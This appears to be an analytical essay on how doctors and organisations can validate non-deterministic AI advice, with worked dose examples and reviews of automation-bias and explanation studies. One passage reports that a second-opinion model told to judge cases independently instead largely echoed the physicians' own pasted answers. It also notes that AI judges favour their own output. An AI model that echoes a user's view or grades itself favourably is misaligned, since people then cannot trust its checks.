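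A majority vote can even be less accurate than a single run. If a model answers a question wrongly on 60% of runs, the majority of three runs will be wrong about 65% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found this effect in small models on most of the hard science problems tested. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a majority of three Gemini runs scored 77.4 on questions about videos, while an ordinary single run scored 78.5. The runs often misread a scene in the same way, so the majority answer was wrong too.

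The two tools also show why making a model deterministic need not make it safer. Suppose an engineer saves tool A's first answer to each question and always returns it. This turns tool A into tool B, which is wrong just as often, and the doctor loses the disagreements that could have warned her. Setting the temperature to zero would work better for tool A, since the right answer is more likely for every question. But wherever the wrong answer is more likely, a model at temperature zero gives it every time. Didenko and colleagues cite a similar warning from the statistician Evan Miller that lowering the temperature may turn variation between runs into differences between questions, which repetition cannot average out. A rule that bars non-deterministic models from critical uses, as one European draft would, excludes tool A and might allow tool B.

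### Whether non-determinism widens the responsibility gap

Someone might still argue that random answers make it harder to hold anyone responsible:

1. Nobody can reproduce the answer for a later inquiry.
2. One good answer does not vouch for the next.
3. Nobody can foresee a particular error, even if everyone knows the error rate.
4. So, when an answer causes harm, the people involved lacked the knowledge that responsibility requires, and nobody can establish afterwards what went wrong.

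The first premise is often true, but an inquiry mainly needs to know what the doctor asked and what she read, and a saved copy shows both. Nobody can rerun a telephone call with a pharmacist either, which is why doctors write down the advice they receive. Akimitsu saved each answer with the model's identifier and the name of the company that ran it, so that others can examine the results even if the model changes, and a hospital could do the same.

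The record should include every answer the doctor received. If she already wants to halve the dose, she can keep asking until she gets a yes. With tool A, when the right answer is no, she has a 40% chance of getting at least one yes in ten attempts. If she saves only that answer, she will appear to an inquiry to have followed the model's advice.

Running the question again can also help investigators decide who is to blame. Suppose they put the stroke patient's question to the model 100 times. If it recommends halving the dose five times, the doctor was unlucky to get that answer, and they might ask why she asked only once. If it recommends halving the dose every time, better testing might have found the error, so the hospital and the developer have more to explain. But this test requires the same model, which may no longer be available. Dai and Fan found one model still listed in a provider's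 catalogue that nobody was running any longer. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) leaves open whether its own study could be run again after ten weeks. Updates and withdrawals obstruct an inquiry into a deterministic model just as much.

Non-determinism limits how fully an error can be explained. An error by tool B may have a cause that can be found, such as a kidney result that never affects its output, but chance may be the only explanation for why tool A wrongly answered yes this time and no on the other runs. The patient can then learn how large the risk was and why the doctor took it, but not why the model was wrong in his case.

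The second premise holds for deterministic tools too, since a good record with one group of patients may not carry over to another. Randomness adds only that a tool that answers a question well today may answer the same question badly tomorrow, and a doctor rarely has two patients who are exactly alike. A long record is still good evidence of the error rate, even when single answers are erratic. At a temperature of 1, a small model that Pinhanez and colleagues tested gave consistent answers to only 11% of questions, yet its accuracy stayed close to 43% in all ten repetitions, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. Testers have to repeat questions, because a single pass cannot distinguish tool A from tool B.

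The third premise matters most because it concerns the epistemic condition. Even a developer with unlimited time to test tool A could not foresee that it will be wrong about this patient at 10:14 on Tuesday. With tool B, someone who had tested the right kind of case could have foreseen the particular error. So if responsibility requires foresight of the specific event, randomness does widen the gap.

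But that requirement seems too strict. Suppose a drug causes serious bleeding in one patient in 20, and no test can show which patients are at risk. A doctor who prescribes it for a mild headache cannot foresee that this patient will bleed, but she is plainly to blame if he does, because she knew the risk and had no good reason to take it. If she prescribes the same drug for a disease that would otherwise kill him, she may not be to blame at all. Her blame depends on whether the known risk was worth taking. Matthias objected that statistics are no guarantee, but doctors are responsible every day for decisions made without guarantees.

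In the dose example, a 5% risk looks reasonable compared with the doctor's own 15%, but whether it was reasonable to stop there depends on the tool. If she knew she had tool A and could spare two minutes, she could have reduced the risk to 0.7%, so she has little excuse for asking only once. With tool B, asking again would not have reduced the risk. So non-determinism can give her more control over the outcome, and more responsibility for it, than a deterministic tool of the same accuracy would.

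Non-determinism also makes luck more visible. Imagine that two equally careful doctors ask tool A about identical patients and both follow its answer. The first doctor gets the right answer and the second gets the wrong one, and only the second doctor's patient has a stroke. The doctors took the same risk for the same reasons, so it is hard to see why one would deserve more blame, although only the second owes her patient an explanation.

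Human advisers also vary, and nobody concludes from this that a hospital cannot be responsible for its physicians' advice. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, physicians disagreed about the typical case about as much as a group split 72 to 28. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), models and physicians rated preventive measures such as screening, and the physicians' ratings varied more. For one patient on a short visit, the median standard deviation was 1.39 for physicians and 0.55 for models.

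The comparison is imperfect, because the first study compared physicians with one another but each model with itself. A fairer test would ask the same physician about the same patient twice. This difference may not matter much to the patient, since chance also determines which physician is on duty. It matters more to the doctor, because a pharmacist who changes his advice can usually tell her what he had overlooked. When a model gives a different answer in a new conversation, the new answer is not a revision of the first, which is not part of the model's input. The change therefore gives her a reason to check but does not show which answer to prefer.

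All of this assumes that someone knows the error rate and that it still applies. If the provider replaces the model with one whose error rate on dosing questions is twice as high, a doctor who relies on the old figure is taking a risk she doesn't know about. This would be true even if both models were deterministic.

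## What it means to validate a system, an answer and a decision

A doctor cannot learn a model's error rate from the one patient in front of her. Someone has to test the model on many patients, and that is a different job from examining a single answer. An instruction that "the user must validate the AI" could refer to any of three tasks:

- System validation tests a tool on many cases, before or during use, against stated criteria. In the dose example, it supplies the figure of 95 right answers in 100.
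- An output check examines one particular answer before anyone acts on it, for instance by comparing it with the hospital's dosing guide.
- A check of the decision asks whether to act on the answer, given what else the doctor knows, what the patient wants and what would happen if the answer were wrong.

A tool that passes its tests will still give some wrong answers. A right answer can also lead to a wrong decision. Even if the guide does recommend half the dose, halving it may be a mistake for a patient who fears a stroke much more than a bleed. A doctor who follows a wrong answer but orders a blood test for the next morning may have decided well, if the test would reveal the error in time.

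People easily confuse these meanings. Suppose the hospital's policy requires clinicians to validate all AI output. The developer has tested the model and sells it as validated, so the doctor assumes its answers are sound and signs the order without checking the one she was given. The hospital treats her signature as proof that she checked it. After the stroke, an inquiry asks why she trusted a model that does badly on patients with kidney disease, a weakness that only the hospital or the developer could have discovered.

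### What an instruction to check must state

Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, a proposed set of procedures for teams that work with AI, argues that governance frameworks may require human oversight without specifying who performs it, what the review criteria are or how to handle exceptions. Software engineers have a standard under which each requirement should be complete, consistent, feasible and verifiable, among other things. Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, propose writing human oversight into a system's requirements in the same way. In their user study, experts gave the resulting documents higher average scores on six of seven measures, though most participants were students and the method has not yet been tested on a real industrial project.

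By this standard, "clinicians must validate all AI output" is a poor requirement. Nobody could establish whether the doctor had met it, and she may not have the time to meet it. A usable instruction would state:

1. what counts as a correct answer;
2. which independent source to compare it with;
3. which parts to check, and how closely;
4. who should do it, with what training and in how much time;
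5. when to stop, and what to do if the check settles nothing.

For the dose question, the hospital could tell the doctor to read the patient's latest kidney result and weight in the record, and to compare the proposed dose with the dosing guide. If the two agree, she may go ahead. If they disagree, or the guide does not cover this patient, she rings the duty pharmacist. The hospital allows two minutes for this, plus the call. The doctor can follow this instruction, and an inquiry can find out whether she did. However, the check uses the guide as the standard of correctness, so it will pass a wrong answer when the guide contains the same error.

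Organisations are most tempted to leave out the fourth item. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that human expertise is useful in checking because it helps people detect errors, and that a person's approval adds nothing by itself. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written materials in a university course, makes similar recommendations from practice. It favours having a named tutor check the material before release over leaving this to students. It also recommends that the university count the time as part of the tutor's workload and log how long each check took and what it changed, so that a decline in checking becomes visible. A hospital could keep the same log. If its doctors spent two minutes on each dose check in January but ten seconds in June, the hospital would know that the instruction was no longer working.

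### Four outputs and how to check them

How much such an instruction can achieve depends on the output. The table applies the five items to four examples.

| | Legal citation | Summary of a 600-page file | Diagnosis | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of correctness | The case exists, supports the point and is still good law | Every statement is true to the file, and nothing important is missing | The patient has the condition | Over many forecasts, events happen as often as predicted |
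| Independent source | A court database | The file itself | A test, a specialist or the course of the illness | None before the event |
| Depth | Read the cited passage and later rulings on it | Look up each important statement, and search for a fixed list of documents | Check the findings behind it, and rule out dangerous alternatives | Check the input data and the past record |
| Competence and time | A lawyer, for minutes or an hour per case | A clerk for false statements, but a caseworker and perhaps days for omissions | A clinician, for minutes or weeks | A statistician for the record, and the user for the inputs |
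| When to stop | After reading the relevant part of every cited case | At the end of the list | When the remaining possibilities would not change the treatment | When no plausible error would change the decision |

The legal citation is the easiest of the four to validate, because a lawyer can check it against an independent source before anyone relies on the claim.

A summary can also be checked against an independent source, the original file, but reading the whole file would defeat the purpose of the summary. Suppose an asylum official receives a two-page summary of a 600-page file. If the summary gives page numbers, she can quickly check its claims. But if it leaves out a medical report on page 412 that supports the applicant's story, she will have no reason to turn to that page. Reading 60 pages at random gives her a 10% chance of finding it. A search for medical reports would be much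 more likely to find it, so the instruction should list the kinds of document that matter in every case. Searching from that list will still miss a decisive document of a kind that nobody thought to include.

For a diagnosis, the independent source may be slow or may not exist. A scan can confirm appendicitis within hours, but no test confirms that a patient's headaches come from tension, so the doctor can only exclude the dangerous causes. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw a related distinction between kinds of knowledge. A user can check a document that a model cites, but she has no source to open when the model weighs conflicting evidence or applies a pattern it absorbed in training. *Position* argues that the most valuable abilities of AI are therefore the ones that people cannot verify. That seems too strong as a general claim, since a scan can confirm a diagnosis however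 the model arrived at it, but it does fit diagnoses like tension headache that no test can confirm.

A forecast is the extreme case because its output cannot be checked in the usual sense. Suppose a model gives a city official a 20% chance that the river will flood a road on Saturday. On Friday she has nothing to compare the figure with, and on Saturday either outcome is consistent with it. She can still make sure that the model used this week's rainfall, and a statistician can test whether its past forecasts were well calibrated. She can also check her decision. If closing the road would do little harm and a flood could drown someone, she should close it whether the true chance is 10% or 30%. An instruction to ask which errors would change her decision is therefore more useful than one to "verify the forecast", which she cannot carry out.

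### How much a test can show

Where output checks are weak, more depends on system validation, whose strength depends on the number of test cases. If a tool errs on a share p of cases, the chance that it gets n independent test cases all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tool with a 1% error rate has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, chance of getting 300 cases all right, and a tool that errs more often has a smaller chance. So testers who see no errors in 300 cases can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the error rate after a test without errors is 3 divided by the number of cases.

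The dosing model makes errors. If the hospital tested it on 300 questions and found 15 mistakes, its best estimate of the error rate would be 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

The figures for small groups are much less certain. If one patient in 20 has a mechanical heart valve, a random sample of 300 includes about 15 of them. Even if the model got all 15 right, its error rate for such patients could still be as high as 18%. To lower that limit to 1%, the testers would need about 300 patients with valves, so they would have to either sample about 6,000 patients at random or specifically look for patients with valves.

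Testing a non-deterministic tool requires both many different questions and repeated runs of the same question. Suppose one team asks 300 questions once each, another asks 30 questions ten times each, and both get 300 correct answers. If the tool repeats its errors on every run, as tool B did, the second team has effectively tested only 30 cases, and the error rate could be as high as 9.5%. But the first team can easily miss intermittent errors. If the tool gets a certain question wrong on one run in ten, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem. Ten runs have a 65% chance of catching it, and it takes 29 runs to reach 95%. A sensible plan would use most runs on different questions and repeat only those where an error would do the most harm.

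These figures are reliable only if the test cases resemble the patients on the ward and the testers know the right answers. If the testers take those answers from the dosing guide, the test measures agreement with the guide, as the doctor's two-minute check does, so both can miss the same mistakes.

### When a check adds errors

Checking a model's answers can increase the number of errors, because the checker may reject correct answers. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets five wrong. The doctor checks each answer by her own judgement, catching 60% of the wrong ones and overturning 5% of the correct ones. On average, she corrects three errors and leaves two. She also overturns 4.75 of the 95 correct answers, and each of these becomes an error because the questions are yes-or-no. The total therefore rises from 5 to 6.75.

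The check breaks even when the errors it adds equal the three it removes, which happens if she overturns 3/95, or about 3.2%, of the correct answers. The better the tool, the harder this is to achieve:

| Model's errors per 100 answers | Errors caught at 60% | Share of correct answers she can overturn before the check does harm |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9 | 10.6% |
| 5 | 3 | 3.2% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6% |

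So an instruction that made sense for a poor model may harm patients after the hospital buys a better one, even if the doctors follow it exactly as before. But the calculation treats all errors as equally bad. A check that prevented three strokes and caused five minor bruises would be worth having, even though it caused more errors than it prevented.

The remedy is for the doctor to ring the pharmacist when she objects to an answer, instead of changing the dose herself. In the example, she objects to 7.75 answers in 100, of which three are wrong and 4.75 are right. If the pharmacist always gets the dose right, only the two errors she missed remain. Her judgement is too unreliable to overrule the model but good enough to decide which answers to check. The stopping rule belongs in the instruction because, with the same skill, she raises the number of errors by changing doses herself and lowers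 it by ringing the pharmacist.

### Outputs with a complete check

For some outputs, a check can catch every error of a certain kind and reject nothing that is correct. In formal verification, someone writes a precise statement about a program, such as that it never crashes, and a proof of it in a language a computer can read. A small program called a proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it therefore doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates while writing proofs, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again.

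Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced in October that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. Such proofs used to take experts years, but this work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The researchers started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many inputs to see whether it fails, and turned them into statements that the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes. The proof checker Rocq confirmed Claude's proofs of these statements. The proofs cover every input within their stated conditions, whereas a fuzz test can try millions of inputs and miss the one that causes a crash, much as 300 test questions leave room for an error rate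 of 1%.

Claude is as opaque as the dosing model and just as likely to vary between runs, but neither property matters when the output is a proof. A good proof is equally reliable whether it came first or after 50 bad ones, and nobody needs to know how Claude found it.

Someone needs to know what Claude proved. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out that no proof checker can determine whether the mathematical description of a program matches the real one, or whether the statement proved is the one people wanted. In an example it discusses, an AI system had to translate a deliberately false step into formal language: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45.) The system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable, and a checker would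 correctly accept the proof.

People write wrong formal statements too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) examined CLEVER, a set of 161 programming problems, each with a human-written formal statement of what a correct program must do. Using three AI systems, they found arguable errors in 80 of the statements. The CLEVER team reviewed these findings and accepted them all. A program proved to satisfy one of those 80 statements might still do the wrong thing.

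Even so, reading the statement is usually far less work than reading the proof. Claude wrote 13 million lines for Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the theorem itself is short, and a program confirmed that its wording matched the version in the standard mathematical library. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports 6.5 million lines of AI-written proof about the code behind the messaging app Signal. These depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which describe the processor and the security properties. That is one line for every 250 lines of proof, though still a lot to read. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the company Succinct says that a cryptographic protocol can require people to audit a thousand lines by hand. Most of its human labour went into the statements and definitions, but it found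 this significantly easier than checking every argument in the original paper.

The proofs also cover only what they state. A dosing calculator that mistakes pounds for kilograms could be proved never to crash and still recommend more than twice the right dose. Programmers call this a logic bug, meaning the software breaks an implicit rule about how it should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Someone would have to think of the rule about kilograms and write it down before the calculator could be proved to follow it.

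This comparison suggests that the doctor's task is hard mainly because there is no easy independent test of the advice, and less because the model is opaque and random. Claude's proofs come from an opaque and random source, yet they are easy to check. A printed rule to halve the dose whenever kidney function falls below a certain level is completely transparent and gives the same answer every time, but it takes a clinical trial to find out whether it prevents more bleeds than it causes strokes. Opacity and randomness add to the difficulty, because the doctor can examine fewer of the reasons behind the advice and testers need more runs, but they hardly matter where a complete test exists.

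### Whether checking costs more than it saves

If the dosing guide settles the question, the doctor could have consulted it without asking the model. Otherwise, she needs the expertise that the model was supposed to supply. Bara calls this the validation paradox, in which organisations adopt AI to relieve their most skilled people and then need those same skills to check its output. A model can write a 20-page report in seconds, but a competent reader may need hours to validate it.

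There is good evidence that checking has become the bottleneck in some kinds of work. By May 2026, one of Anthropic's models had reported 23,019 possible software flaws, but outside security firms had reviewed only 1,900 of them, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Anthropic blamed a shortage of people. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) used language models to settle a mathematical question about a machine-learning method. Verification took 11 conversations with the models and 12.5 hours, and the paper concludes that such work mostly shifts human effort from producing arguments to checking them. For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues interviewed 27 people in small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria in 2023, when models were much weaker. The hard part for them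 was usually making a draft defensible enough to send to a client, rather than writing it, and they would not give some tasks to AI at all.

The objection is weaker where confirming an answer is easier than finding it, as with the rare infection that a blood test can confirm. Whether a check is worthwhile then depends on how long it takes to prevent one error. If a check takes one minute and catches three errors in 100 answers, with no false alarms, preventing each error takes 33 minutes, which is justified if the error could cause a stroke. If a check takes 20 minutes, preventing each error takes 11 hours. That might still be justified, but a doctor with 30 patients does not have the time, and if she is told to check every answer anyway, she will just sign without checking.

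One reply is to check a sample, a method Bara adapts from factories, where inspectors test some items from each batch. Sampling is a good way to validate a system but does little for the individual case. Of the 1,900 reported software flaws that reviewers examined, 90.8% were real. If the reviewers had chosen them at random, one could infer that roughly 1,900 of the 21,119 unexamined reports were false, but not which ones. A hospital that checks one dose in ten will notice if the model gets worse, but this does not protect the patients whose doses nobody checked.

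Another response is to focus checking on the riskiest answers, which requires some signal of which answers are doubtful. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which studies the use of AI in regulated firms, found that reviewers had to examine all the output of a tool that gave no such signal. When the tool cited its sources and stated its confidence, they could keep errors within the permitted limit by reviewing 49% of the output. This held on new cases in 17 of 20 set-ups. In the other three, reviewers would have trusted the signal too much.

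Checking by risk also fails if people misjudge the risk. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), 30% of the drafts contained an error. When reviewers were told the true rate, they looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When the instructions gave the rate as 3%, reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the 40. Checking less saved 21 minutes per draft but added an average of 135 minutes later, because the experiment counted each missed error as 600 minutes lost. Reviewers corrected the error whenever they looked up a line that exposed it. The reviews were staged and the time penalties invented, but the results suggest that a hospital should tell its doctors the model's current error rate and exactly what to look up.

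The easiest way to check one AI system is with a second. Suppose the hospital adds another model that is also right 95% of the time, and whenever the two disagree, the doctor rings the pharmacist, who always resolves the disagreement correctly. If the models' errors are independent, they disagree on 9.5% of questions, and the error rate falls from 5% to 0.25%, the share that both get wrong. But if they share three of every five errors, they disagree on only 4% of questions and the error rate is still 3%. The hospital therefore needs to test both models on the same questions first, to see how many errors they share.

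Liu and colleagues are sceptical of using AI to check AI output because the process has no outside source of truth. They report that AI judges favour longer answers and their own output, and that models asked to correct their own reasoning often make it worse. In *The Checking Problem*, a tool that verified its own work took 2.3 times as long and was the only version to exceed the error limit. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty formal statements they examined.

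The audit of CLEVER went much better, even though its checkers were also AI systems. They had to support their objections with arguments or counterexamples, which the researchers could examine. This suggests how a hospital should use a second model. If the model only reports that the first answer looks right, the doctor has another opinion that she cannot inspect. If it searches 200 pages and points to a note from last spring that records a clot, she only has to read that note to check the objection.

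Organisations can also avoid repeating the same check. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that a scientist sets out an argument in a paper once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to do the checking again. Liu and colleagues propose storing pieces of reasoning in a form that experts can inspect and endorse, so that later users benefit from the first check. For example, a pharmacist could approve a rule for patients with kidney disease once, instead of 40 doctors each working it out. This helps only if the model's advice follows the approved rule, and each doctor still has to check that the rule fits her patient.

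None of these replies removes the need for someone who can work out a dose. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity* treats a second system as a checker that can become unavailable. While that system works, the organisation needs less human expertise and has less reason to pay for the practice that maintains it, which involves doing some tasks slowly by hand. If the second system then fails, the hospital has to rely on a doctor who may not have calculated a dose unaided for a year.

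## How well people check AI advice

Even a practicing doctor may not notice that an AI's answer is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion too readily, or to miss what it fails to mention. Psychologists first described it in aviation, and researchers have since studied it by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice. The results help determine whether a duty to validate is fair, because it is unfair to demand a check that careful people cannot make.

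### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received error-free advice scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model.

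The gap was probably wider on the three misleading cases, since the scores are averaged over all six. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the misleading ones was about 28 points. Automation bias does not explain the whole gap, because a physician who spotted and ignored every error would still have had less help than a colleague who received correct advice. The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice.

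*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations that thirteen family doctors in Spain held with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only some. The right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three 74.6% of the time when the suggestions were visible and 62.3% when they were not. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors made the same mistake 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they could not. That difference of 17 points could be due to chance. Because hard cases mislead both people and models, a study that only counts how often people agree with wrong advice will exaggerate automation bias.

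Experience gives some protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

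People can also give AI too little weight. In a study one researcher described to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its assessments did not make them more accurate on average. The assessments improved the radiologists' accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

Physicians sometimes failed to adopt correct AI advice and sometimes gave up right answers after seeing wrong advice in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). Each of the 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites its sources, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who had been wrong switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time when CORA was right,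 and those who had been right kept their answer 64.6% of the time when CORA was wrong.

Suppose the doctor in the dose example behaves like these physicians, and her errors and the model's are independent. She is wrong and the model is right in 14.25 cases out of 100, and she corrects her answer in about nine of them. She is right and the model is wrong in another 4.25 cases, and she switches to the model's wrong answer in 1.5 of them. Her accuracy rises from 85% to about 93%, which is slightly lower than if she had followed the model every time.

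### Whether the pair does better than the AI alone

Many other experiments follow this pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments, mostly with older systems that classify things. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of the spread between results) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

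Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier one. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, and worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers did only small audits, so individual figures may be wrong. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a measurement of the AI alone, so most of this research can't show whether the human improved on the AI's answer.

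How well a person and an AI perform together depends largely on which of them is better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 analysis, the pair outperformed the human by 0.46 when the human was better, but underperformed the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. MIT Sloan quotes Malone's explanation that people who are better than the AI are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. This is a problem for the duty to validate, because a hospital that buys a better model also makes its doctors less suited to checking it.

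Trials with doctors show that how they work with a model matters too. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, simply gave physicians access to one. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested a version of GPT-4 that compared its assessment with the physician's and commented on where they disagreed. The 70 US physicians in the trial scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when they consulted the AI after forming their own view, and 85% when they consulted it first. The AI alone scored 87% (the paper's abstract gives 90%), which was not significantly different from either group that used it.

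The second-opinion version had a flaw that a doctor could easily reproduce. The physicians pasted in their own answers along with the case. The researchers had told the model to assess the case independently, but the transcripts suggested that it did not. If so, the model's agreement partly repeated what the physician had just written.

A person and an AI working together sometimes do better than either does alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5% of questions correctly on their own, and people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions that GPT-4o could not solve by itself. Conversation can apparently do more than let a person choose between their own answer and the AI's. However, GPT-4o is an old model, and a person has less to add to a model that rarely fails.

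Participants in most experiments never learn whether they were right, which may also explain the poor results. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 studies behind the 2024 analysis. Human-AI pairs tended to do better than the better of the two working alone when participants received both explanations from the AI and feedback on outcomes, but worse when they received explanations without feedback. These comparisons are between different studies, so something else may explain the pattern. Still, doctors rarely find out whether a halved dose was the right one, and a hospital could at least tell them how often they were right when they overruled the model.

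### Explanations and sources

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only as far as they let the user verify the answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out. A user who has only this answer must trust it or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the path, she can check whether it crosses a wall and catch many of the AI's mistakes, even if it is worse at mazes than she is. Most explanations instead list the features that influenced the answer. If an AI predicts that a defendant will reoffend and cites his age, the user can agree that age matters and still not know whether the prediction is right.

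Fok and Weld list results for 29 tasks. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three the AI's answers and confidence scores produced a similar benefit without any explanation. However, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they classified two similar tasks, both involving questions about long texts, differently.

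A check can also expose a flaw in the AI's answer without settling the question. If a suggested path through a maze crosses a wall, the user knows that this path fails, but there may be another way out. Similarly, if the model recommends halving a dose because of a kidney result that is not in the patient's record, the doctor knows that the argument is bad, but halving the dose might still be right.

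Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of helping people check AI answers. They asked 162 members of the public to judge AI answers to questions about three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three passages most relevant to the answer, and the third had an explanation written by a language model. The last two rows of the table follow from the published averages.

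| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |
| Right answers rejected | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

The groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but their mistakes did. People who read the AI explanation accepted most of the wrong answers, while people who read the passages rejected many right ones. If the same rates held for a tool that made five errors in 100 answers, readers of the passages would object to about 19 answers, including four of the five errors. Readers of the explanation would object to about four answers, including two of the errors. The passages are the better aid if the doctor makes a quick call to the pharmacist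 after each objection, but not if she reverses every answer she objects to.

The participants had some excuse for trusting the explanations. The instructions said that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had asked that AI to justify the answer.

Even a real source can mislead. In the dermatology study, physicians rated whether CORA's citations supported its answer. When CORA was wrong and no citation seemed to support it, physicians who had initially answered correctly kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases. When a citation seemed to support the wrong answer, they kept theirs in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the second group of questions may have been harder. The physicians also had good reason to take citations seriously. Among questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found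 a supporting citation and 65.8% of the time when they did not. A doctor who uses citations as a guide will therefore usually do well, but will be most at risk when a wrong answer comes with a convincing citation.

One large experiment seems to contradict Fok and Weld. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 US radiologists on 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation. However, GPT-4 was itself more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning (80% against 75%). Among cases where every version of the advice was equally right or wrong, the reasoning no longer gave a significant advantage.

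In the same experiment, radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses followed a wrong first suggestion at least 63% of the time, compared with at most 31% in the other groups. This is surprising because alternatives might be expected to encourage doubt. The comparison is rough, since the versions of the advice were wrong on different cases.

Pictures that highlight what influenced an AI's answer have done little to help people check it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when highlighting was added, but the further gain was not significant. In a 2023 randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and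 visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Fok and Weld's argument explains both findings, since a highlighted region shows where the AI found its evidence but seldom whether the diagnosis is right.

### Warnings and better displays

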